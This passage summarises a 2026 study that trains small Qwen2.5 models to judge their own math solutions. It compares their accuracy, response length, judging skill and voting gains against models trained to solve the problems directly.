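If models are poor judges of their own work, another option is to train them to judge it. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of three small Qwen2.5 models. One version earned rewards for solving mathematics problems, and the other only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right. Half of the solutions it judged were right, so it couldn't do well by always approving. Both versions trained for 1,000 steps with the same batch size.

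The table shows averages over six sets of mathematics problems.

| | Accuracy, trained to solve | Accuracy, trained to judge | Tokens, trained to solve | Tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 20.2% | 21.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

The models trained to judge solved about as many problems as the models trained to solve, with much shorter responses, even though they got no direct reward for solving. Alternating between the two kinds of training worked slightly better, with gains of 0.9 to 2.5 points over training to solve. The rewards for judging came from known answers, so the method still relies on outside help, but only during training.

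The models trained to solve may be a weak baseline, though. The main results leave out the untrained models' scores. In a separate test of the smallest model, where the answer was a majority vote over many attempts, training to solve raised its Math500 score only from 52.2% to 54.2%.

The models did become better judges. When judging a different model's solutions, the smallest model was right 62% of the time after training to judge, compared with 46% both before training and after training to solve. For the largest model, training to judge had little advantage over training to solve (69.5% versus 68.8%).

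The researchers tested whether better judgment carries over into a model's own reasoning by having GPT-4.1 insert mistakes into the opening steps of solutions to 1,545 problems. The 7-billion-parameter model recovered more often after training to judge than after training to solve. The paper gives these results only in a chart, and a model can recover without finding the mistake if it ignores the faulty steps.

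The voting test separates the effect of better checking from that of extra attempts more cleanly, because the number of attempts stayed the same. The smallest model judged each of its attempts, and these verdicts were combined with the vote. After the model was trained to judge, adding its verdicts raised its score from 55.2% to 56.4% on Math500 and from 25.8% to 27.2% on Olympiad problems, but made no difference on Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions. The untrained model's verdicts changed its scores on the first two sets by at most 0.2 points and lowered its score on Minerva from 14.3% to 10.7%.
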